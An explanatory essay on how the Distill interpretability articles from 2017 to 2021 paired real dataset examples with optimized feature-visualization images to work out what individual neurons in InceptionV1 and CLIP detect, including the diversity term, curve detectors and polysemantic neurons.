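# Dataset Examples and Feature Visualization in the Distill Interpretability Articles, 2017 to 2021

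## How researchers examined neurons in image networks before 2017

A neural network that classifies photographs contains thousands of internal units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number that rises when certain patterns appear in the image. To identify those patterns, researchers have relied mainly on two kinds of picture. A dataset example is a real photograph, or a crop of one, that makes the neuron fire strongly. An optimized image is a synthetic picture made by a program that adjusts the pixels until the neuron fires strongly, a procedure called feature visualization. Between 2017 and 2021, Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, published a series of articles in the online journal Distill that showed the two side by side as evidence of what single neurons detect. Both kinds of picture, and the idea of pairing them, predate the series.

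### Networks, neurons and activations

Most of the Distill articles study InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) and entered in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and a program in the competition has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". InceptionV1 takes in a 224 by 224 pixel color image, passes it through 22 layers of learned weights, and outputs a score for each class.

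Nearly all of those layers are convolutional, so they slide small filters across their input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The layer then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation at that position. An activation of zero can therefore result from a sum just below zero or a strongly negative one.

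*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a later Distill article, describes a layer's output as a cube of activations. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the filter, or channel. In InceptionV1, the layer mixed4e has 14 by 14 positions and 832 channels, so a single photograph produces 163,072 activations there. Because a channel runs the same detector at every position, "neuron" in this literature often means the whole channel, and a label such as 4e:55 refers to channel 55 in layer mixed4e. Pooling layers shrink the grid of positions, so a late neuron draws on a much larger part of the photograph than an early one. Training sets the weights without anyone choosing what each neuron will detect, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

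### Two procedures

Finding dataset examples requires only the network and a set of images. A researcher runs every image through the network, records the neuron's activation for each, and looks at the images with the highest activations. For a convolutional neuron, researchers usually record the activation at the position where it is strongest and display the image patch that feeds that position. Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did this with about 10 million image regions held out of training. They removed near-duplicate crops of the same spot and displayed the highest-scoring regions that remained.

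If a neuron fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. They add that the collection may lack the most informative images, and that the customary top nine may show only one of several things the neuron responds to. Some researchers tried to narrow down the cause within each image. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the top images for a unit and mapped which regions of each one produced the high activation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the activation back down through the layers to show which structures in the patch had stimulated the neuron.

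Optimization dispenses with the collection. It starts from an image of random noise, x, and computes the neuron's activation, a(x). Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, then gives the gradient ∂a/∂x: for every pixel, how much a small change in its value would raise or lower the activation. The program moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it,

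x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size, and repeats until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out. Training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

In this plain form the method usually fails. The activation climbs, but the image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that a person can't recognize as anything. Of the vast number of possible images, very few that excite a neuron resemble photographs. It is less clear why the noise is high-frequency. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that opened the Distill series on neurons, attribute an important part of it to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, since both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*,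 had tentatively proposed another explanation. They measured first-layer edge filters and found an average activation of 90 for the five that respond to the coarsest patterns, against 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. A second-layer neuron that combines both may need much larger weights on the weaker signals from the fine filters. The gradient travels back through those same weights, which would amplify fine detail at every step.

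Researchers have three main kinds of remedy. Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step, but they also weaken real edges. Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep raising the activation. Learned priors use a second model, trained on real photographs, and limit the search to images that this model can generate or to which it assigns a high probability. The results look the most realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second model.

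### Early results, 2009 to 2015

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the optimization method under the name activation maximization. They considered dataset examples first and saw two difficulties: how many to keep and how to combine them, and how to tell which part of an input had caused the activation. Searching only among existing images also seemed to them a needless restriction. So they looked for the input of a fixed overall size (a fixed norm ρ) that maximizes the activation h of a given unit:

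x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Without the limit on size, the program could often raise the activation simply by making the pixel values more extreme. Erhan and colleagues used networks that were small by later standards and trained them on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. They ran the optimization from nine random starting points for each unit, and to their surprise most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that each unit responds most strongly to one dominant pattern, and that displaying this pattern characterizes the unit well. On image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the runs no longer converged on one pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the simpler data were easy to model.

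They also compared optimization with a technique that samples whole inputs from a generative network while holding one unit switched on. They called the two methods complementary, because optimization yields a feature without showing which examples would fit it, while sampling yields examples and leaves the researcher to decide what they have in common. The same reasoning applies to optimized images and real photographs, which Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) soon showed together in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They had trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One of its neurons separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, where answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. To check that the neuron's preferred input was a face, they printed the 48 test images that activated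 it most and, underneath, one optimized image. Both methods indicated a face, although the paper noted that the top images may reflect noise and that the optimization may get stuck in a local optimum.

Zeiler and Fergus objected in 2013 that a single input optimized to activate a unit gives no information about the unit's invariances, meaning how far the input can vary while the unit keeps firing. Patterns from the training set give some information about these invariances.

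Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about dataset examples the same year, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). From images the network had not trained on, they picked those that most activated a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the layer's output φ(x). They then picked the images that maximized the inner product of φ(x) with a random vector v, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. On handwritten digits, and on ImageNet with AlexNet, the top images for random mixtures seemed to share as much meaning as the top images for single neurons. They concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations and that individual neurons have no special status.

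That conclusion rested on inspection by eye, and later measurements weakened it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that the directions of single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Olah and colleagues reported that, in their experience, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. Even so, if the top photographs for an arbitrary mixture of neurons also look alike, dataset examples alone are weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues is better known for finding that barely visible changes to a photograph, computed by optimization, could make a network misclassify it. Such adversarial examples seem closely related to the noise that plain feature visualization produces.

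By 2015 the regularized images were good enough to examine neuron by neuron. Yosinski and colleagues released a program that displayed, for any channel of a network much like AlexNet, nine optimized images beside the nine training images with the highest activations, along with the channel's live response to a webcam. One channel's top nine training images all showed dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the camera. The optimized images partly showed the flowers, while the nine photographs did not show them at all. Another channel's top nine contained only human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions. These two channels were chosen from many because they were striking, but they give a reason to look at more than the real images with the highest activations.

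Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) brought optimization to a wide audience in June of that year with *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. Starting from noise, they produced recognizable bananas when they made neighboring pixels correlate as they do in natural images. When they optimized for "dumbbell", the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it, so the optimized image could reveal a flaw in what the network had learned. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already detected, rather than what a chosen neuron detected, which turned clouds into birds and dogs. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015). The pictures became a small art movement, and the research behind them, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018)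 recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, continued with the study of individual neurons in Distill.

### Two attempts at variety

One optimized image can show only part of what activates a neuron that responds to several distinct kinds of image, or facets. Starting the optimization from different random points had not reliably helped, so two groups used real images to guide it.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, wanted to see the different "styles" of one object class. They took the activations of training images in fc7, the layer just before the class scores, and clustered them within each class. They then maximized the class score while letting the gradient pass only through the fc7 neurons that were active for a chosen cluster. *Feature Visualization* summarizes this step as optimizing for the cluster centers, but the procedure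 was less direct. The method produced separate images of a class that differed in scale, angle, color or content, whereas earlier methods had combined parts from all the styles in one image. Wei and colleagues also switched off random halves of the neurons in fc6 and fc7, which changed the style of the image more than a new random start did.

Wei and colleagues' demonstrations covered output classes but no hidden neurons, and according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), they showed only two facets per class. To get natural colors, Wei and colleagues pulled each patch of the image towards the most similar patch in a database, which for class images contained real photographs of the same class. Some of what looks like information the network learned about a class may therefore have come from the photographs.

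Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image for the optimization and did not modify the gradient. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", they recorded the 4,096 activations in layer fc7 for each of the roughly 1,300 training images in the class. They compressed these activations to two dimensions, so that similar images lay close together, and grouped the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster and started the optimization from that blurry average instead of from noise. The ten results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The results for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. The network labeled two of the produce images "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store",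 as it could also do with real photographs of fruit on display.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden neurons, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each one most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed, first in pose and color and then in the kind of object. For one neuron in fc6, the method produced what looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The neuron's top 15 photographs contained turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and they proposed that it detected "something underwater". They could not determine whether the neuron merged these things or their clustering had failed to separate them, even after trying two other visualization techniques.

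Optimization did not always stay close to the starting image. One run that began from a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper, and for one hidden neuron, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into the same yellow dog. When the result did stay close, the starting image might have had too much influence. The average of 15 photographs could contain faint traces of the originals, which the optimization might then recover. Nguyen and colleagues had evidence for and against this. Starting from a blend of two photographs, optimization produced an image of the same general type as one of them, but with different details. They also set the number of clusters by hand, so the ten facets per class don't show how many facets a neuron has. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that this approach "had limited success", and in 2017 they tried to get variety from the optimization itself by adding a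 diversity term that makes several images for one neuron differ from each other.

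## 2017 to 2019: why Olah and colleagues showed both kinds of image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, with an appendix of optimized images for every channel in layers mixed3a to mixed5b of InceptionV1. They began by asking what the examples should be examples of, a question that applies both to searching a dataset and to optimizing an image. The answer must be a quantity to maximize, such as a detector's activation at one position, its activation across the whole image, or the network's score for a class. For most of the article they maximized the activation of a whole channel. In the early layers, where a detector covers only a small patch, the resulting image looks like one small pattern repeated in tiles.

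### What each kind of picture adds

The photographs that activate a neuron most contain whatever makes it fire, along with other things that tend to appear beside that cause. Optimization changes an image by following the gradient of the neuron's activation, which doesn't push the image toward things that merely accompany the cause in photographs.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed dataset examples and an optimized image for each of four neurons in mixed4a, with a question as the caption. The caption for 4a:6 is "Baseball—or stripes?" The photographs suggest baseball, and the optimized image suggests stripes. The other three captions are questions about whether 4a:240 detects animal faces or snouts, whether 4a:453 detects clouds or fluffiness, and whether 4a:492 detects buildings or sky.

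They reported no test that would settle these questions, such as testing 4a:6 on stripes unrelated to baseball. "Cause" here also means only something that raises the network's response. The 2015 images of dumbbells included arms because arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell". Optimization leaves out coincidences in the photographs that the neuron ignores, but keeps those that the network has learned to rely on.

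Optimization can also produce images that a collection may not contain. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white pictures to a neuron for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They could also ask how a given image would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well.

Olah and colleagues argued for dataset examples because of their variety. A single optimized image shows one facet of a neuron at an extreme, while photographs differ from one another without any special effort, and a researcher can pick out those that activate the neuron only weakly. For neuron 4a:492, they showed the full range of activation, from lowest to highest: an image optimized to minimize activation, the photographs with the lowest activations, some with slightly negative activations, some with slightly positive ones, those with the highest, and the usual optimized image. Negative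 values exist only before the ReLU function turns them into zeros.

Someone who has guessed from optimized images what a neuron responds to can also use photographs to test the guess, by predicting which ones will activate the neuron and then checking whether they do.

### From unregularized optimization to real photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert placed all these methods on a spectrum, ordered by how strongly each restricts the images it can produce. Unrestricted optimization, which yields noise, is at one end. Frequency penalties come next, then random transformations, then learned priors. Dataset examples are at the other end, because a dataset search can return only images that already exist.

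The order reflects a trade-off. With weak restrictions, the images depend on little besides the neuron, which keeps out misleading correlations, but they may have little to do with the images the network processes in use. Strong restrictions make the images realistic but bring the correlations back. Using a very good learned prior is much like searching the dataset, and it produces images with the same misleading correlations.

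Their own images are towards the weaker end and used no learned prior. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The program adjusted the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies rather than separate pixels, and scaled them so that all frequencies carried equal energy. It treated color in a similar way to remove the usual correlations between red, green and blue.

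They could not tell whether this last change only speeds up the search or also restricts the result. Ordinary optimization kept improving as they ran it for exponentially more steps, so it might eventually have produced the same images. But the change seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other restriction switched off. If it does restrict the result, some of the images' clean appearance comes from the method and not from the neuron.

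### The diversity term

The diversity term measures how much several images, optimized together for one neuron, differ from each other. The measure has to be one that gradient steps can improve. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took their measure from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another.

For each image, the program computes the Gram matrix G of a layer. If h_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), then

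G_ij = Σ_{x,y} h_i(x, y) · h_j(x, y).

An entry on the diagonal, G_ii, measures how strongly channel i fires over the whole image. An entry off the diagonal measures how much two channels fire in the same places. The program then writes out each matrix as one long vector, vec(G), and compares every image p with every other image q by cosine similarity:

C = − Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} [vec(G_p) · vec(G_q)] / (‖vec(G_p)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖).

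It maximizes C together with the neuron's activation.

In a simple example, a layer has two channels and we compare two images. In the first image, channel 1 has an activation of 2 at one position, channel 2 has an activation of 1 at another, and everything else is zero. The Gram matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the second image the two channels' activations are swapped, so the diagonal is 1 and 4. The dot product of the flattened matrices is 4·1 + 1·4 = 8, and each has length √(16 + 1) = √17, so the similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47. The sum includes the pair in both orders, so C = −16/17, or about −0.94. Two identical images would give −2, and two images that activate separate channels would give 0, the highest possible value.

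Because G sums over positions, moving the same pattern to another part of the image leaves C almost unchanged. Making the pattern stronger doesn't raise C either, since cosine similarity ignores overall size. To raise C, the images have to differ in which channels fire, or in which ones fire together. Style transfer uses the same matrices to make two images more alike. The documentation of Lucent, a later version of the authors' software, describes the diversity term as a penalty on that likeness. The code the authors later released for neuron 5a:9 makes four images at a time and gives the term a weight of 100.

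Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. This happens because the formula rewards differences in which of the layer's channels fire, or fire together, whether or not those differences affect the neuron. They also noted that the images may differ in unnatural ways. They thought that clustering real images, as Wei and colleagues had done, could separate the facets more naturally, though such clusters might be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on different data. They had little idea which form of the diversity term works best. Mordvintsev had introduced the term and Olah refined it, and Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, built a method called faceted feature visualization on that work.

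### Four neurons

Plain optimization produced one curvy pattern for neuron 4a:97, and adding the diversity term produced four different ones. The four still seem to belong together, and the neuron still detects curvy shapes in a broader sense.

The plain optimized image for neuron 4a:143 showed a pair of eyes and edges that curved only downward, so a viewer might conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert revised the guess to fur texture. They then checked it against dataset examples, which broadly supported it. One example showed a spoon whose texture and color were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

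The spoon is good evidence because it has the fur texture but is not a dog, so a neuron that detects dogs' heads should not respond to it, whereas one that detects the texture might. The check was informal, though. The authors judged the photographs by eye, already knowing what they hoped to find, and did not report how many fitted.

Neuron 5a:9 responds to balls. Its diverse images showed several types of ball but blended them, so soccer balls were not clearly separated from golf or tennis balls. Those types still have an obvious common description, unlike the cats, foxes and cars in the diverse images for neuron 4e:55. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such mixtures as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

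*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used optimized images to reject the explanation that neuron 4e:55 detects something cats and cars have in common, such as a smooth outline or a shine. Photographs alone cannot easily rule this out, because a photograph of a cat would contain the shared property along with the rest of the cat. The optimized images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. If the neuron responded only to a shared property, there would have been no reason for optimization to add whiskers.

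The argument depends on the premise that everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire. Olah repeated this premise in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that optimization "separates correlation from causation". AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses the argument to make a prediction. If the neuron detected sleekness, a varied set of optimized images should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to that explainer, researchers who tried this with similar neurons got only cats and cars.

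This is a strong case against any simple shared property, but the premise fits plain optimization better than optimization with a diversity term. The diversity term can add details of its own, as the stray eyes showed, and it favors images that are far apart over anything halfway between a cat and a car. Dataset examples are a safeguard because if real cats and real cars both activate the neuron strongly, neither is an artifact of the diversity term. The list of facets is also less settled than the general conclusion. In 2017 Olah and colleagues described car bodies and two types of animal face, and in 2020 they described cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

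Olah and colleagues found further evidence in the network's weights that some mixtures of features do not appear to be accidental. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, using windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car neuron's connections spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network had a separate car feature before it combined cars with dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

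Other mixtures do have a visible explanation. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron in mixed4e that responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike. The authors noted that neurons with several unrelated meanings start to appear in mixed4d, and advised readers to double-check such neurons with both diverse optimized images and dataset examples. In mixed5b, the last of these layers, most optimized images were "nonsensical collages", and readers would usually need both kinds of image to identify a subject.

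### Optimized images as labels

In March 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which used feature visualization to explain how InceptionV1 classifies a particular photograph. They took the activations at one position in the photograph, sorted them by strength, and labeled each neuron with its optimized image. They called this a semantic dictionary. The user sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of reading that neuron 538 fired a little. The article's interfaces then used attribution to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer such as "Labrador retriever".

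The labels were only optimized images. The authors chose them "to avoid spurious correlation", but noted that other methods would also work. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For instance, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the length and droop of the ear and in what surrounds it.

The 2017 article had warned that one optimized image may show only one facet of what a neuron responds to, and a dictionary with one image per neuron has the same problem. The authors discussed this in a section on whether users should trust the interfaces, where they acknowledged that some neurons respond to mixtures such as cats and cars. They suggested either showing diverse images for these neurons or replacing single neurons with combinations that have a clearer meaning.

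That section describes dataset examples as one of three checks from the 2017 work. The authors optimized images without a learned prior, so that the images' content was causally linked to the neuron's firing. They also inspected real images across the range of activations and used the diversity term to look for other inputs that make the neuron fire. These checks support the labels for many neurons in InceptionV1. However, the authors had chosen that network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not yet know why, so the same labels might work less well in other networks.

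In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors also proposed another use for real images, though they only sketched possible interfaces for it. Koh and Liang had developed a way to estimate how much each training image influenced a network's answer. Olah and his co-authors imagined extending this to hidden layers, to find the training images that did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire on a given photograph, or to make those detectors count towards "Labrador retriever". Such images helped to shape the network but need not activate the neuron strongly themselves, whereas top dataset examples are chosen because they activate the finished neuron.

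On the same day, Google released Lucid, the software behind the images, along with notebooks that run in a web browser. Olah and Satyanarayan announced the release in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on the company's research blog. With a click, anyone could use the notebook for the 2017 article to generate optimized images like those in the original. The notebook could not reproduce the dataset examples because of constraints on the use of ImageNet, so outsiders had to obtain the photographs and search them on their own.

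### Activation atlases

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) used photographs to determine which combinations of neurons to show, and optimization to draw them. The researchers ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and optimized an image to match each average. One cell in a late layer seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". In a wider test with several pairs of classes, such patches caused the intended misclassification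 in about two in five images. An atlas can show only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and a badly chosen grid can average away important features.

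## 2020 to 2021: from the strongest examples to the whole activation range

In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, began a new series of Distill articles with *Zoom In*. They proposed to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, along with the weights that connect neurons into what they called circuits. Interpreting the weights requires correct descriptions of the neurons, and *Zoom In* uses both optimized images and dataset examples to check those descriptions. Optimized images show that a pattern causes a neuron to fire. Dataset examples show what the neuron responds to in practice, and whether it also responds to a second kind of stimulus.

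Top dataset examples do the second part of that job poorly. If a neuron fires strongly for one thing and weakly for another, its top photographs will show only the first. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown photographs from the whole activation range of one neuron. Between 2020 and 2021, the group at OpenAI began to sample that range systematically, label the photographs and count them.

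### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The first was that feature visualization reliably produced curves. The second was that ImageNet photographs with strong activations contained curves at the expected orientation, while those with moderate activations tended to contain flawed or slightly rotated ones. The other five rest on the neurons' responses to drawn curves, on rotating photographs until one neuron stops firing and the next one starts, on the weights leading into the neurons, on the later neurons that use them, and on a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced their behavior.

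Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven arguments could not exclude a second stimulus, but concluded that any such stimulus must be rare or must activate the neurons more weakly than curves do.

Some of these tests become laborious for more complex features. For example, a researcher needs a 3D model to draw dog heads from every angle. *Zoom In* discusses a neuron that seems to respond to dog heads whichever way they face. Its optimized image has an impossible geometry but clearly shows parts of a dog's head, and the photographs are consistent with it. Olah and colleagues called this combination alone "quite a strong argument".

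In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from the same year, Olah explained what the optimized image adds for one such neuron, 4b:409. The neuron responds to photographs of dogs, but it might be detecting only snouts, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. The optimized image combined snout, eyes and fur in one arrangement, which fits a dog-head detector better than either alternative. This is still a judgment by eye, and the head in the image could not exist. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

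### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures for every significant neuron in eight widely studied vision models (the announcement also gives the number as nine). Unlike Google's 2018 notebooks, the site offered dataset examples as well as optimized images. According to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020), it also had DeepDream images and plots of how strongly a neuron responds to artificial test patterns.

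Each neuron in Microscope had its own link. If someone wrote that 4c:447 detects cars using a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237), a reader could open all three and judge the claim. OpenAI reported that Microscope cut the time to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that this speed had been essential in finding some unexpected features. But the dataset examples on the site were the crops with the largest activations, so readers could not see examples from the middle of the range.

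### Neuron 3b:379

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined the middle of the activation range in *Curve Detectors* (2020), an article about ten neurons in mixed3b. They chose curves as a modest step beyond edges. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces.

Every optimized image Cammarata and colleagues made for these neurons showed a curve, even with the diversity term. This is good evidence that no other kind of image excites the neurons about as much as curves do. But an optimized image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and they worried that a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary activations. It might respond weakly to messy versions of the pattern and just as weakly to something unrelated.

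"Curve Detectors" concentrates on one neuron, 3b:379, because the next steps required manual labor. The neuron's activation before ReLU averaged about −200, and it fired in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, activations became exponentially rarer as their strength increased.

They then drew photographs at random from each part of this range. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or flawed in some other way. Near zero, most crops showed straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. No second subject appeared in any part of the range.

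Many of the crops that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, and the neuron was responding to the curves in them. Someone who saw only those crops might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues identified the curves using attribution. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight on 3b:379 to get that earlier neuron's contribution. They then optimized an image to match the absolute values of these products. This produced a drawing of whatever had excited or inhibited 3b:379 in each crop, and the drawings showed curves.

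The method has two weaknesses. The real connection passes through a small intermediate layer, and combining the weights this way ignores one ReLU, as *Zoom In* notes. The weights on earlier curve detectors also form a curve, so a drawing based on them may look somewhat curved even when the crop contains little more than noise. This matters more for crops in which a person sees no curve than for clocks, which plainly have a curved edge.

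Cammarata next labeled more than 800 crops by hand, a fixed number from each band of 100 units of activation, without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many crops that he had not labeled as curves still made the neuron fire. Attribution drawings revealed subtle curves in many of these, and the article suggests that in such cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images.

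#### Contribution to expected value

The bands contain very different numbers of crops, so these labels do not directly show how much of the neuron's activity concerns curves. If every crop counts equally, strong activations barely appear on the chart, and even most of the crops labeled as curves lie where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to labeling errors. They also doubted that a neuron's many very weak activations matter much to the rest of the network.

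They therefore weighted each activation level by its size. A level a contributes a · p(a) to the neuron's average output, where p(a) is the probability of that level. Suppose that out of 1,000 crops, 890 leave a neuron at zero, 100 give it an activation of 10, and 10 give it an activation of 200. The weak activations contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the average and the strong ones contribute 200 × 0.01 = 2, so two-thirds of the average output comes from 1% of the crops. If all the strong crops and a tenth of the weak ones show curves, curves account for (2 + 0.1)/3, or 70%, of the output.

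For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. Cammarata and colleagues considered this measure conservative and thought the rest were labeling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The attribution drawings support labeling errors as the explanation for many crops. But the remaining 45% is a large share, and part of the case for dismissing it depends on drawings that may exaggerate curves. The result is much stronger for high activations than for low ones.

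#### Drawn curves and tilted cups

Clear curves are rare in photographs and come without measurements, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own. The best of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing the color or brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes had large effects. Cammarata and colleagues took this as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

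When tested with drawn curves, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which was hard to explain. Its dataset examples were photographs showing the tops of cups and pans from the side and above. Based on these, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They added that whether to describe a neuron at this depth in the network as detecting a shape or an object is partly subjective.

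Photographs also narrowed the description of another family of neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). These fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. That contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background, but the dataset examples also included changes in detail with no object boundary, so the article rejects describing the neurons as boundary detectors. Its images optimized with the diversity term contained extra patterns, which the article says probably lay outside the area to which the neuron effectively responds. If so, these patterns, like the stray eyes in the 2017 images, did not make the neuron fire.

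Cammarata and colleagues expected their study of curve neurons to take a week, but it took months. They wrote that they had still understood the basics at first glance, and that optimized images and dataset examples together are strong evidence of what a neuron does. The longer investigation supports this for curves, but curves are a favorable case because they are simple, easy to draw and detected close to the input.

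In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, looked for small groups of directions in InceptionV1's activations instead of single directions. They found that the curve detectors all read from a single continuous structure, or manifold, of curves. Each neuron still responds to curves at its own orientation, as the 2020 article reported, but on this account the network represents curvature with the whole family of neurons, each of which picks out part of a continuous range.

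### Neurons in CLIP

In March 2021 Goh and colleagues applied the same methods to CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They studied the half that processes images, mainly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4. Many of its neurons respond to a subject in several forms. Petrov and Goh found the first of these neurons through dataset examples. It responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to pictures of the word "spider".

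Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. For their preliminary survey of the layer, they looked at optimized images, top dataset examples, and the English words that most activated each neuron when rendered as images. All three come from the top of the activation range, so a neuron could seem interpretable and still respond to something else at lower activations.

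Some polysemantic neurons responded to superficially linked things, such as one that fired for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" and suggested that the subjects overlap in one facet, here perhaps the spelling, and then spread out in separate directions, but they had not ruled out coincidence. If conjoined neurons are real, they add a third possibility to the two considered earlier for neurons like 4e:55, in between one shared property and several unrelated subjects.

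Descriptions of a few neurons also helped predict the model's mistakes. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to dollar signs. When Goh and colleagues printed "$$$" in eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a classifier built on CLIP labeled 36.4% of them "piggy bank". When they printed "trash" instead, it labeled 95.4% "waste container". The text may also have acted through other neurons, but pictures of what these neurons responded to had suggested which words to try.

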